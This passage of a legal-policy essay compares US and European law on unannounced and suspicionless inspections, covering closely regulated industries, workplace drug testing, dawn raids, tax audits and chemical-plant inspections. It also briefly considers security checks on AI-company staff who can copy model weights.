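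The list shows how far the exception spread, but it may overstate the exception's current reach, because 16 of the 18 decisions came before *Patel*. A closely regulated trade can also still win a challenge to warrantless inspections. The list includes dealers in precious metals, but in the same 2018 decision, as Hartz explains, the court held that warrantless inspections of all their records were unnecessary. Only one dealer in three years had refused an inspector's request.

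Judges also disagree about how much an industry's danger to the public matters. According to Hartz, three federal appeals courts have treated it as one factor since *Patel*, while a fourth seems to require it. A reactor would satisfy either approach, but a coin dealer might not.

### A kennel licence as consent

Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at the Kansas homestead where he lives. Under state law, anyone who accepts a kennel licence consents to routine inspections, and the state can revoke the licence of an owner who refuses an inspection. Since 2018 the law has forbidden inspectors to give notice. If nobody makes the premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, the owner owes $200.

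Johnson and Hoyt sued, and a trial judge dismissed their case. In 2024 the appeals court revived their Fourth Amendment claim and sent it back for more evidence. Working from home gave Johnson no extra protection, because the exception can cover a business run from a house.

Kansas wanted the court to treat all businesses that house animals alike, including breeders and pet shops. Judge Hartz refused, since a dog at a training kennel has an owner who will notice if it comes home thin. He counted 34 states that regulate pet businesses, but only nine that allow unannounced, warrantless inspections of boarding or training kennels without a complaint. In *Burger*, the Supreme Court cited 38 states with similar junkyard laws, so a Kansas kennel owner had less reason than a junkyard owner to expect such visits.

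Hartz then checked where surprise would help enforce the state's rules. An owner couldn't enlarge a cramped pen in the time it takes to get a warrant. Even an unannounced inspector couldn't prove that a dog had missed yesterday's meal. Dirty water bowls were a better example for the state, but chronic neglect would still show in the condition of the dogs. He wanted evidence from actual inspections that inspectors could not enforce the rules with ex parte warrants. The Supreme Court required less of New York in *Burger*, where it was enough that stolen parts move quickly.

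A state can't make a licence depend on giving up a constitutional right, so Kansas couldn't win simply by producing Johnson's licence. Kansas accepted that its licence condition could stand only if the inspections were lawful. An owner can learn from a licence what to expect, as the pawnbroker did in *Biswell*, but the licence can't make an unreasonable search reasonable. The nuclear regulator also relies on consent through a licence, but its position is safer because the Court in *Dewey* used nuclear power as its example of a new industry dangerous enough to qualify for warrantless inspection.

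### Tracking boats and car journeys

Regulators can now inspect some businesses continuously without visiting them. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry a GPS tracker. According to Courthouse News, the tracker reports the boat's position every minute at sea and every six hours in dock, and the owner can't switch it off. Frank Thompson and four other lobstermen challenged the rule.

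The lobstermen who challenged Maine's tracking rule lost in November 2025 in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maine. *Dismissal Of Lobsterman's Constitutional Challenge To Maine Tracking Rule Upheld* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the court found all three parts of the *Burger* test satisfied. *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (Noyes, 2025) quotes the judges calling the searches "minimally intrusive".

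The First Circuit also held that commercial lobstering is a closely regulated industry, according to Mealey's. Hartz recounts that another appeals court had rejected a similar tracking rule for charter fishing boats in 2023, because it considered them a separate industry from commercial fishing and not a closely regulated one.

A tracker addresses one of the concerns behind the third part of the test very well, because it follows every boat alike and no official chooses whom to watch. But the Court developed the test for visits of limited duration. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), a law firm supporting Thompson, objected that the device keeps reporting when a boat is moored or making a trip unrelated to lobsters. Its other argument, that lobstermen should get precompliance review even if their trade is closely regulated, is weaker because it is hard to reconcile with *Patel*, where the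 Court treated the exception as a more relaxed alternative to the ordinary rule.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from a technology company, as Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026) reported. The ruling was of limited help to Thompson, because the First Circuit had already treated the tracking as a search and upheld it as reasonable. On 5 October the Court declined to hear his appeal, according to AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. That refusal doesn't mean the justices agree with the First Circuit, but about 1,200 Maine lobstermen remain subject to tracking.

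A similar dispute over car journeys in New York is still open. The city requires car services to report the time, driver and location of every trip. It says it needs the data to enforce its rules on driver fatigue and passenger safety, according to *Privacy an asymmetrical risk for the rich* in Spear's. Wheely, a chauffeur company that wants to compete on privacy, sued and lost in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules*, 2026).

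Judge Colleen McMahon gave two reasons why the rule was constitutional. She held that car services are closely regulated, and that they have precompliance review in any case, because they can challenge the rule in state court before facing a penalty. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Wheely, replies that a court has no particular demand to review when the city wants every record all the time. It adds that if the right to sue makes the rule constitutional, anyone who sues must lose.

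Wheely has a good argument but must present it to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court that accepted the same kind of state lawsuit as precompliance review in 2025. That case concerned a New York law that lets local governments penalise landlords who don't supply rental information. The Liberty Justice Center notes that landlords could challenge the scope of the demands in state court, so the judges could distinguish that case from one about a rule that fixes the scope in advance for everyone. Wheely's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026).

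### Foreign inspectors at American chemical plants

In the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, Congress set out the steps for consent and warrants when international inspectors come under the convention. It didn't rely on the exception for closely regulated industries.

The government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason. Without consent, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. A judge can consider either application without hearing from the owner.

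This procedure does little to reduce the surprise of routine inspections, because plants that handle dual-use chemicals already get at least 48 hours' notice under the treaty. The notice period also leaves some time to ask a judge for a warrant.

A warrant for a challenge inspection could be much harder to get. The accusing country's case might depend on an informant it won't name, and an American judge might not accept that as probable cause. The treaty lets a government take its constitutional limits on searches into account when it grants access, but the government must still try to show by other means that it is complying. No judge has had to decide whether another country's accusation is enough for a warrant, because no country has requested a challenge inspection.

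## Random testing of workers in safety-sensitive jobs

The cases on closely regulated industries concern premises, goods and records. But a drunk engineer can also wreck a train, and inspecting the locomotive won't reveal that he is drunk. When the US government began ordering drug tests for workers in safety-sensitive jobs in the 1980s, judges had to decide whether officials could demand a urine sample from someone who had shown no sign of using drugs, and whether the government must first show that drug use had already caused harm.

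### The special needs balance

Under the special needs doctrine, a court first asks whether officials have a purpose, such as preventing crashes, beyond ordinary crime control. If they do, the court weighs the intrusion on the person against the danger. It also asks whether officials could still prevent the danger if they were allowed to search only people they suspected.

Airport screening easily meets the legal test for suspicionless searches. Its purpose is to keep bombs off planes, the search is brief, and everyone goes through it. If screeners could search only suspicious passengers, a bomber could avoid being searched by looking ordinary.

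Taking blood or urine is more intrusive than scanning a bag, and the Supreme Court has treated blood and urine tests as searches. Three of its decisions show how much danger a government must prove to justify these tests.

### Railway crews

Railroads had forbidden their crews to drink on duty for about a century, and usually dismissed anyone they caught. But they relied on supervisors and co-workers to notice drinking, and caught few people. In its brief, the U.S. Department of Justice cited a 1979 study that classed 23 percent of operating staff on seven railroads as problem drinkers, though problem drinkers do not necessarily drink at work.

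In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered rules that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) wrote after reviewing accidents from 1972 to 1983. The FRA found at least 21 significant train accidents in which alcohol or drugs were a probable cause or contributing factor. The accidents killed 25 people and injured 61. According to a later count, impaired workers caused 45 accidents and incidents between 1975 and 1983, one of which forced a Louisiana community to evacuate.

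The rules required railroads to take blood and urine from every crew member directly involved in a major accident. They also allowed breath or urine tests after certain violations, such as speeding or ignoring a signal. Each test followed an accident or a violation, so the testing was not random. But a crash is evidence about the train and its crew as a group, and the railroad tested each worker without evidence that he in particular had used drugs or alcohol.

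A federal appeals court held that the railroads needed such evidence, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. It reasoned that an impaired worker can kill many people before anyone notices the impairment. After a crash, investigators often can't tell who contributed to it, and alcohol and drugs leave the blood during the investigation. A warrant would add little, since the rules already fixed who had to take a test and when.

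The Court found the intrusion limited because medical staff collected the samples, nobody had to watch the worker urinate, and railway workers already accepted close regulation of their fitness for duty.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result but doubted that post-accident tests would deter anyone. He pointed out that few people go to work expecting a major crash, and that a worker who isn't deterred by the risk of injury is unlikely to be deterred by the risk of losing his job. The chance of a post-accident test on any given day is also close to zero. Random testing is a better answer to Stevens than anything in the majority opinion, because a worker can face a random test on an ordinary day.

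Justice Marshall, in dissent, thought the Constitution required probable cause for a search this intrusive. He also noted that urine can show drug use from up to 60 days earlier, so a test could count against someone who was sober at work. The rules also let prosecutors obtain the samples. The majority answered that the FRA relied mainly on blood tests, which do show recent use, and that nobody had shown prosecutors had used the samples. Marshall replied that courts had blocked the rules for much of the short time they had existed, so the lack of prosecutions proved little.

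Marshall was right to worry about the samples, because if prosecutors can use the results of a safety test, the test's purpose is no longer clearly separate from crime control. The government could have solved this by barring prosecutors from using the results, as the US Customs Service did in its own programme.

### Customs officers

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* on the same day. The Customs Service required a urine test from employees seeking jobs in which they would intercept drugs, carry a gun or handle classified material. It could not cite any crashes to justify the test. The head of the agency said he believed the agency was "largely drug-free", and no more than five (0.14 percent) of about 3,600 employees tested positive.

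By five votes to four, the Court upheld the tests for the armed and drug-interception jobs. An officer who uses drugs may sympathise with smugglers, take their bribes or shoot badly, and the Court thought the government could act before any of this happened. It gave little weight to the fact that few tests were positive, since the programme was meant to prevent harm as well as catch users. This is reasonable up to a point, because airport screeners rarely find bombs either, but one would also expect few positives if there had never been a problem.

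Justice Scalia had voted to uphold the railway tests, where the government had evidence linking drug use to accidents. He dissented in *Von Raab* because the government could not cite a single case in which drug use had led a customs officer to take a bribe, misuse a gun or leak a secret. Reason's *Urine — or You're Out* quotes him calling the programme an "immolation of privacy and human dignity in symbolic opposition to drug use".

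Smugglers had often tried to bribe customs officers, and several officers had accepted. The government had no evidence that drug use had anything to do with the bribery.

The Court did not rule on the jobs involving classified material. It agreed that the government has a compelling interest in protecting truly sensitive information, but the agency's list of jobs appeared to include baggage clerks, messengers and animal caretakers. The Court sent the question back to the lower court to determine which employees were likely to see such information.

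### Political candidates

In 1990 Georgia began requiring candidates for high state office to pass a drug test. Three Libertarian candidates sued. When the state's lawyer was asked whether Georgia had a problem with officeholders abusing drugs, he replied that "there is no such problem as we sit here today". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the candidates, eight to one, in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997).

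Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, found no "concrete danger" that could justify testing people without suspicion. The hazards Georgia described were hypothetical, and the test was a poor way to prevent them. Candidates chose their own test date within the 30 days before they qualified for the ballot, so all but the most addicted could stop taking drugs in time to pass. Rivals and the press also scrutinize candidates constantly. Georgia's only remaining reason was to show its commitment to fighting drugs, and Ginsburg held that this symbolic need could not justify the tests.

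Chief Justice Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, argued that a state did not have to wait for a drug addict to become governor before requiring drug tests. He pointed out that the Customs Service had no documented drug problem among its employees either, and that a governor who used drugs would be at least as open to blackmail as a customs officer. He also suspected that the majority would have called Georgia's test too intrusive if it had been random.

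| | Railway crews | Customs officers | Georgia candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record of harm from drugs or alcohol** | At least 21 significant accidents | None cited | None |
| **Warning before the test** | None, because nobody can predict a crash | About five days | Candidate chooses the date |
| **Other ways to notice drug use** | Poor: supervisors caught few violators | Poor: officers are hard to supervise | Good: rivals and the press are watching |
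| **Result** | Upheld, 7–2 | Upheld, 5–4, for armed and drug-interception jobs | Struck down, 8–1 |

The last two decisions are easier to reconcile given the difference in warning time. Traces of a drug can stay in the body for up to 22 days, so a customs officer with five days' notice could not be sure of passing, while a candidate could give himself weeks of notice.

### Does a government need past incidents?

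A government has to show a concrete danger before it searches people without suspicion, but it does not have to show past incidents. In *Chandler* the U.S. Supreme Court said that a demonstrated drug problem would strengthen the case for testing but is not always necessary. Without one, the government has to explain how a person in the job could do serious harm, why ordinary supervision would miss the warning signs, and how the test would help.

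When the danger is a rare catastrophe, it seems right that the government should not have to show past incidents before randomly testing workers. A clean record is weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare, and requiring past incidents would prevent the government from acting until after the first disaster.

It is unclear how convincing the explanation has to be. Rehnquist's account of a blackmailed governor was about as plausible as the Customs Service's account of a blackmailed officer, and neither he nor the Service gave an example. The majority in *Chandler* stressed that Georgia's officials do not typically perform high-risk, safety-sensitive tasks. This suggests that judges will more readily accept a prediction of harm when the harm is physical and a single lapse could cause it. They have said much less about harms that are severe but indirect.

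### What makes a job safety-sensitive

Nuclear plants were an early example. In *Skinner*, the U.S. Supreme Court compared train crews to people with routine access to dangerous nuclear facilities, citing two 1988 decisions on testing at nuclear plants in Nebraska and Washington state. The comparison was based on access, which is a better criterion than job title because a cleaner who can enter a control room may be able to do more damage than a manager in another building.

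Other courts have extended the safety-sensitive category to jobs very different from reactor work. AELE, which summarises court rulings for law enforcement agencies, describes a lieutenant at a juvenile detention centre who lost his job after a random test found cocaine. A federal appeals court upheld the testing because it helped keep the detained children safe.

*Federally Mandated Drug Testing of Transportation Workers* lists two decisions from 1988, before the Supreme Court had ruled on the issue, in which trial judges stopped the Army and the Justice Department from testing civilian employees without suspicion. In 1989, the appeals court in Washington, DC, reviewed both programmes and allowed testing for some jobs but not others.

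The Army had classed certain civilian jobs as critical. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Cheney*, the appeals court let the Army randomly test pilots, aircraft mechanics and guards, but not the laboratory workers who handled other people's urine samples. A laboratory worker on drugs might mix up two samples, and an innocent person might lose his job. The court considered the link between drug use and that harm too remote, though the harm was serious. In *Harmon v. Thornburgh*, a Justice Department case, the same court allowed random tests for employees with top-secret clearances but not for ordinary criminal prosecutors.

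A general wish for honest and efficient staff is therefore usually not enough to justify random testing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs* also concludes. A later edition adds that tests used mainly for criminal enforcement are likely to be unconstitutional.

### Does random testing prevent accidents?

American railways test workers at random, in addition to conducting the tests that the Court upheld in *Skinner*. The Federal Railroad Administration reported that 0.9 percent of more than 50,000 random drug tests in 1991 were positive, down from slightly above 1 percent in 1990. Among workers tested for reasonable cause, the share positive for alcohol or drugs fell from 5.4 percent in 1988 to 2 percent in 1991.

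The fall is consistent with testing having deterred drug use, but there was no comparison group, and drug use may have been falling anyway. Supervisors may also have begun to order tests on weaker grounds, which would lower the share of positives even if drug use stayed the same.

In 1991, railroad workers tested for cause were only about twice as likely to test positive as workers picked at random. The comparison is rough, because the for-cause figure includes alcohol and a railroad can order such a test after a worker breaks a rule, even if the worker seems sober. Still, it fits the Court's view that supervisors are bad at spotting impairment, and a railroad that tested only for cause would miss many users.

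None of these figures measures accidents. Some of the workers who stopped using drugs may never have used them near a train, and their stopping would lower the positive rate without making the railway safer.

Accidents continued after post-accident testing began. In January 1987, with the new rules in force, Conrail locomotives ran through a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak train. Sixteen people died, and the engineer and brakeman tested positive for marijuana. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents, reviewed the rules' first full year and was still looking for more ways to stop railway workers from using alcohol and drugs on the job. This gives some support to Stevens's doubts about deterrence, though nobody knows how many crashes would have happened without the rules.

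Simply comparing the number of drug-related crashes before and after the rules would be misleading. The FRA's later count averages about five accidents and incidents a year, so even if testing halved the true number, the drop could take years to show. Investigators also find more drug use once they test every crew, so the count could rise while the railways became safer. Levine and his colleagues faced the same problem with injury logs in California.

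A better study would introduce random testing in some randomly chosen railway divisions before others, then compare the two groups on all accidents caused by human error, whether or not anyone tested positive. Trucking would suit this design better than railways, because it has many more drivers and crashes.

### Staff with dangerous access

A few employees of a frontier AI developer can copy a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Like the nuclear workers in Nebraska, these employees are dangerous because of what they have access to.

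The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that checks its staff on its own initiative, although other laws may. Willis, writing as head of the ACLU of Virginia, a civil liberties group, noted that an employer needs individual suspicion to give an employee a lie-detector test but not a random drug test.

A private company can count as acting for the government when it tests workers under government rules. In *Skinner*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated railroads this way when they carried out tests the rules required. It reached a similar conclusion about tests the rules only allowed, because the government had overridden conflicting state laws and union contracts, claimed a right to see the results, and barred railroads from bargaining away their power to test. An AI company that checked staff under a similar law would probably be acting for the government too.

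The government could pass such a law before any theft occurred. The Court has accepted the interest in protecting truly sensitive information, and *Harmon* shows that judges will rely on it. But the government would have to explain what harm a thief could do with the weights, and limit the checks to people who can copy them. Covering everyone at the company would repeat the Customs Service's mistake of including baggage clerks.

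Checks on the job are the easiest to defend. A company can log every access to the weights, require a second person to approve each copy, and search bags and work laptops when employees leave a secure room. These exit searches resemble the routine searches at airports and courthouses that the Court mentioned with approval in *Chandler*. Logs and approvals intrude even less, since they record what an employee does with company property.

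Searches of the body are harder to justify, because a urine test can't show whether someone has copied a file. The government would have to argue, as it did in *Von Raab*, that drug users are easier to bribe or blackmail. That argument succeeded partly because customs officers are hard to supervise, whereas a company can record everything an engineer does on its systems. Access logs are also far more precise than scrutiny by colleagues, which Rehnquist argued in *Chandler* was too vague for a government to have to rely on.

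None of the three decisions allowed officials to search a worker's home or private phone. Even a routine housing inspection needs an administrative warrant under *Camara* if the occupant refuses entry. The Court accepted the railway tests partly because they revealed little beyond alcohol and drug use, whereas a phone can expose years of messages and photographs. If the company kept good logs, officials would rarely need to search a home or phone without suspicion. If the logs showed that an engineer's account had copied a model to an outside drive at two in the morning, investigators would have evidence about a particular person and could use it to ask a judge for an ordinary search warrant.

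## Unannounced inspections in European law

European judges ask whether the inspection scheme as a whole, including the chance to challenge a visit afterwards, protects people well enough against abuse, whereas an American court usually starts by asking whether inspectors needed a warrant. In Europe, the lack of a warrant counts against the government, but strong court review after the visit can make up for it.

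The main rule is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states and protects private life, the home and correspondence. A person or company that loses in its own country's courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The judges there ask three things about an inspection:

- whether it has a basis in law, and whether that law is clear enough to limit what officials may do
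- whether it serves a legitimate aim, such as public safety or the prevention of crime
- whether it is "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that the government has good reasons for it and that the intrusion is proportionate to the aim.

Nearly every inspection scheme has a legitimate aim, so cases usually depend on the limits in the law and on proportionality. Governments get some leeway on proportionality, and more when the premises belong to a company.

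### Raids on suspected cartels

On 19 November 1985 French competition inspectors raided 56 companies at once, after a trade association complained that large construction firms were breaking the law. They took several thousand documents, some about contracts outside the investigation. An ordinance from 1945 let them do this without a judge's authorisation. Three road builders eventually received fines totalling 14 million francs.

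In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held for the first time that a company's premises can count as its "home" under Article 8. The European Community's top court had refused to do so in 1989. The human rights court accepted the need for surprise, since the firms might otherwise have hidden the evidence. But it ruled against France because the inspecting agency alone decided whether to raid, how often, for how long and on what scale, with no warrant from a judge and no senior police officer present. France had already changed its law so that, from December 1986, a judge had to authorise such searches and could stop one midway.

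France had also argued that its courts could review the raids afterwards. The companies replied that they could seek that review only years later, when contesting their fines. A later Czech case showed why such review is not enough.

In November 2003 Czech competition officials arrived at Delta Pekárny, a bakery company they suspected of coordinating prices. Staff refused to let the officials copy all the staff's emails, saying that some were private or irrelevant, and the competition office fined the company about €11,500 for obstruction. Gibson Dunn (2014), a law firm, explains that the office's director had authorised the raid without specifying which documents the inspectors expected to find. Delta appealed against both the obstruction fine and the cartel decision. The Czech courts did not examine in either case whether the raid had been necessary, or whether it had been too long or too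 broad.

The European Court of Human Rights found a violation by four votes to three. If no judge approves a raid beforehand, a court must be able to review the facts behind it afterwards. An appeal against the eventual fine might not provide that review, because a company can be guilty of price fixing and still have suffered an excessive search. The court also objected that Czech law had no rule on destroying copies made during a raid.

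The Czech authority stopped its raids for at least a few weeks after the ruling, according to Wolters Kluwer's *No More Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic*. Mondaq's *Czech courts definitively upheld fines for the bakery cartel* reports that the Czech courts later examined the 2003 raid and found it legal. The state had therefore violated Delta's rights by failing to provide a proper review, even though the raid passed one about fifteen years after it took place.

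### Deutsche Bahn and the second complaint

The European Commission, the EU's executive, carries out its own dawn raids under Regulation 1/2003, a competition law. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. A company must submit to an inspection ordered by formal decision (European Commission, *Explanatory note on Commission inspections*, 2024), and can be fined up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for obstruction. The Commission needs a judge's approval to inspect business premises only if the company resists and national law requires that approval before police can force entry. It always needs a judge's approval to search a director's home.

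The decision must state the subject of the inspection, and under the regulation (EUR-Lex, 2009), officials may use what they collect only for its original purpose. This rule was central to a dispute with Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company.

In March 2011 the Commission raided Deutsche Bahn because it had evidence that the company was giving its own subsidiaries unfair rebates on electricity for trains. Steptoe's *The fine line between fortuitous discovery and fishing expedition* recounts that the Commission also told its officials before the raid about an unrelated complaint against DUSS, a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that runs freight terminals. The officials then found documents about DUSS. On the second day of the three-day raid, the Commission adopted a new decision that let them investigate the terminals too, according to Noerr's *Dawn Raids*. The Commission ordered another inspection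 on the same subject in July.

Deutsche Bahn argued that all three inspections were unlawful because no judge had approved them. The EU's General Court rejected its case in 2013. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed that the Commission needed no warrant, because EU courts can fully review its decisions afterwards. But it annulled the two inspection decisions about DUSS. JD Supra explains that the Commission knew about the other suspected infringement and had left it out of the first decision, so the company could not defend itself properly.

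The Commission may still open a new case if its officials come across evidence by accident. An accidental find is hard to tell from a hidden search, since an official leafing through a folder looks the same either way. The Court of Justice therefore limited what the Commission may tell officials before a raid, because officials who don't know about a second complaint can't be looking for evidence of it.

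The European rule that officials must keep to the subject of their inspection decision is closer to Justice Brennan's dissent in *Burger* than to the majority opinion, which let police use a junkyard inspection to look for stolen cars. But the rule is hard to enforce unless someone notices when officials stray. Wolters Kluwer's *Dawn raids* advises companies to have trained staff and lawyers present to check for this.

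The cartel and Deutsche Bahn cases all began with suspicion, so they justify surprise but not random selection.

### Copying a whole server

Norwegian tax auditors can inspect a company's records without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In January 2003 they told a holding company, Bernh Larsen, that they would audit its accounts. When they came to its offices in March 2004, they asked for a copy of everything on its server. Several other companies shared the server, which also held employees' private emails. A backup tape of the server contained 112,316 files, only a small part of which mattered for the audit.

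In *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), the companies objected, and both sides agreed that the tax office would keep the tape in a sealed envelope until the complaint was decided. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Norway by five votes to two, partly because of this arrangement. The majority also relied on the year's notice, the companies' right to have a representative present when auditors opened the tape, and the duty to return or delete whatever the auditors didn't need. If a company refused to cooperate, the tax office would simply estimate its tax.

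The two dissenters argued that the law allowed auditors to review a company's archive but not to copy it and take it away. They had a good point about the law, since even Norway's Supreme Court had admitted that its answer did not follow directly from the text.

The sealed envelope is useful well beyond tax audits. An inspector can arrive unannounced, copy the records and seal the copies, and the company can then object before anyone reads them. This gives the company the precompliance review that the US Supreme Court required in *Patel*, and no evidence disappears in the meantime. Sealing works only for records, not for physical conditions such as a switched-off methane monitor.

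Although the tape was sealed, Norwegian police got a court order in 2006 to seize it for a fraud investigation, and tax officials helped them go through it. The ordinary tax review was also too slow for a safety regulator, which would need an answer within days. The government told the Strasbourg court that the tax office had held the tape for almost six years, repeatedly agreeing to postpone its own inspection.

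Norwegian tax auditors can also copy a personal phone if it is likely to contain business information. A committee of the country's Supreme Court allowed this in April 2026 by two votes to one, according to Raa and Matre in *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access personal mobile phones*.

### Italian tax inspectors

Italian tax inspectors often give no warning, whereas Bernh Larsen had a year's notice. Their visits are therefore the closest of these cases to a random surprise inspection. Twelve companies and one sole trader complained about 13 such inspections. In six of these inspections, officers arrived on the day their local chief signed the authorisation.

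Some authorisations gave a reason, such as a low declared income or several years without an audit. Four said little more than that the revenue police were acting on their own initiative. Officers visited one company on 18 different dates.

In *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Italy had violated Article 8 because its law left officials with "unfettered discretion". They awarded each applicant €3,200. Italy's highest court had held that an authorisation to enter business premises did not have to give reasons, so a judge reviewing one later would have had none to check. A company could go to the tax courts only if the inspection led to a tax bill, possibly years afterwards. An official called the Taxpayer's Guarantor could hear complaints sooner but could only make recommendations.

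The judges were prepared to let inspectors choose businesses without suspicion, based on size, risk or the time since the last audit, as long as the criteria were binding. Such criteria resemble the neutral plan behind an American administrative warrant. The judges also worried, as American judges have less often, that if the public can't see which businesses get inspected, officials can appear to follow the criteria while picking whomever they like.

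Italy must now require inspectors to justify each visit. By the time an inspection starts, the owner must know the reason for it, what it covers, the right to have a professional assist, and the consequences of refusing. An owner who thinks the inspectors are breaking the law must also be able to get a quick, binding ruling before the inspection ends. Inspections can still be unannounced under these requirements, because an inspector can hand over the explanation at the door.

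Italy amended its law in 2025, but Rovagnati (2025) argues in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU* that the change does not satisfy the Italgomme judgment. The Strasbourg court ruled against Italy again at the start of 2026, this time over tax officials' access to bank data (Data Protection Report, *Tax authorities' access to individuals' banking data*, 2026). Article 8 therefore also applies when officials collect records from a bank instead of visiting the taxpayer.

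### Routine inspections of chemical plants

None of these cases involved a physical danger. For physical dangers, the EU has the Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town contaminated with dioxin by an accident at a nearby chemical plant in 1976. It covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances and sorts them into two tiers by quantity. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, and one with 25 tonnes is in the upper.

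National authorities must include every site in an inspection plan, whether or not they suspect a violation. By default, they must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years. They can set different intervals if they systematically assess each site's hazards, considering at least the harm an accident could do and the operator's compliance record.

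A region with 40 upper-tier and 60 lower-tier sites would need 60 visits a year at the default intervals. After an assessment, the authority might visit the ten most worrying upper-tier sites twice a year, the other 30 every two years, and the lower-tier sites every three years as before. That would take 55 visits a year, and the ten most worrying sites would get twice as many as they would by default.

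Once an authority has made such an assessment, the directive sets no maximum interval between visits, so a site that looks safe could go many years without one while its record of compliance goes out of date.

The directive also requires for-cause inspections as soon as possible after serious complaints, accidents and near misses. If inspectors find an important violation, they must return within six months. If safety measures are seriously deficient, the authority must stop the operator from using the site or the affected part of it.

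The Seveso directive lets national authorities decide whether to announce visits. Routine inspections examine a site's technical, organisational and management systems, where most defects would take a long time to conceal, so an authority would need surprise visits mainly to check things like alarms.

A surprise visit under a Seveso plan would avoid many of the objections in *Italgomme*, because the plan lists every site and the authority uses known criteria to set the intervals between visits. The public can also find out when inspectors last visited a site, which makes favouritism easier to spot. National law would still have to limit what inspectors may look at and let operators challenge inspections in court. Inspections under other EU laws, including the AI Act, must also respect the right to privacy.

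### Approval before or review after

The table compares the safeguards for business premises. Homes get more protection on both sides of the Atlantic.

| | US: ordinary business | US: closely regulated industry | European Convention | EU competition raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who approves the visit?** | A judge, unless the owner consents | The legislature, by statute | A judge or the agency, depending on national law | The European Commission |
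| **When can a court review it?** | Before | Usually after | Before, or promptly after | After |
| **What evidence is needed?** | A neutral plan is enough | None about the site | None for a tax audit, if the law limits officials' choices | Reasonable grounds for suspicion |
| **What if it was unlawful?** | A court can block the inspection or exclude evidence from a criminal trial | The same | Compensation, and the state must fix its law | The EU courts annul the decision, and the Commission can't use the documents |

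Approval in advance is better than review afterwards when the visit itself does the damage. Officials who have seen a trade secret will still know it after a court orders them to delete the copied file. Compensation of €3,200 is also unlikely to make a tax authority more careful.

Review after an inspection is better than prior approval at catching inspectors who misuse a lawful visit, because the judge hears from both sides and knows what the inspectors did. A judge asked to approve the first Deutsche Bahn raid would have seen a sound case about electricity rebates and probably nothing about the freight terminals.

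## Whether suspicionless inspection is fair to those inspected

An inspection can be lawful and still be unfair. Officials who arrive unannounced at a well-run plant take up its managers' time, read its papers and may frighten its staff, although no one there has done anything to prompt the visit. Anyone who defends the inspection has to explain why these people should accept that burden.

### What a hazardous business owes its neighbours

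One argument starts with the people who live on the other side of the fence:

1. A business that exposes others to a grave risk without their agreement owes them good reason to believe that it is controlling the risk.
2. Its own word is not a good enough reason, because it can save money by cutting corners and outsiders can't see whether it has.
3. So it owes them a check by someone independent, whether or not anybody suspects it of anything.

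The duty to give assurance should grow with the possible harm and with how one-sided the risk is. Every driver exposes pedestrians to a risk of death, but the first premise need not justify unannounced brake inspections in private garages, which few people want. Most people travel by car, so they impose this risk on one another and share the benefits. The legal scholar George Fletcher distinguished such reciprocal risks from one-sided ones in 1972. A family living next to a store of chlorine imposes no comparable risk on its owner. A large chlorine release could also kill hundreds of people, while a driver is unlikely to kill more than a few.

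This argument supports inspection without suspicion, but it supports unannounced inspection only for violations that a plant could hide if warned. After an announced inspection, neighbours have good reason to trust the relief valves but much less reason to trust the gas alarm, where violations are easier to hide. The argument also counts against regulators who keep their results secret, because neighbours who never hear the results may be safer but have no assurance that they are.

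A second argument for suspicionless inspection is that evidence of a violation may come too late. If a hazard gives no sign until it kills someone, officials who need such evidence before they inspect cannot prevent the first deaths. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. OSHA had last inspected the depot in 1985.

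The timing argument is weaker where warnings come before serious harm. Someone complained about the Kentucky coal mine before anyone died there, and a small leak can prompt an inspection before a large leak occurs. But workers may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs, and a broken emergency system may appear to work until it is needed.

Companies also gain from inspections. A plant that spends $200,000 a year maintaining its valves has to compete with plants that don't. Its owner has good reason to want her rivals inspected, and she can't reasonably ask for that while refusing inspection herself.

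### Choosing the trade

Another common defence is that nobody has to sell guns or store chlorine. People who enter such a trade know that inspectors will come, and they profit from the trade, so they have accepted its checks.

David Hume attacked a similar argument, that people consent to their government by staying in the country, in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract". He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on it, though he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

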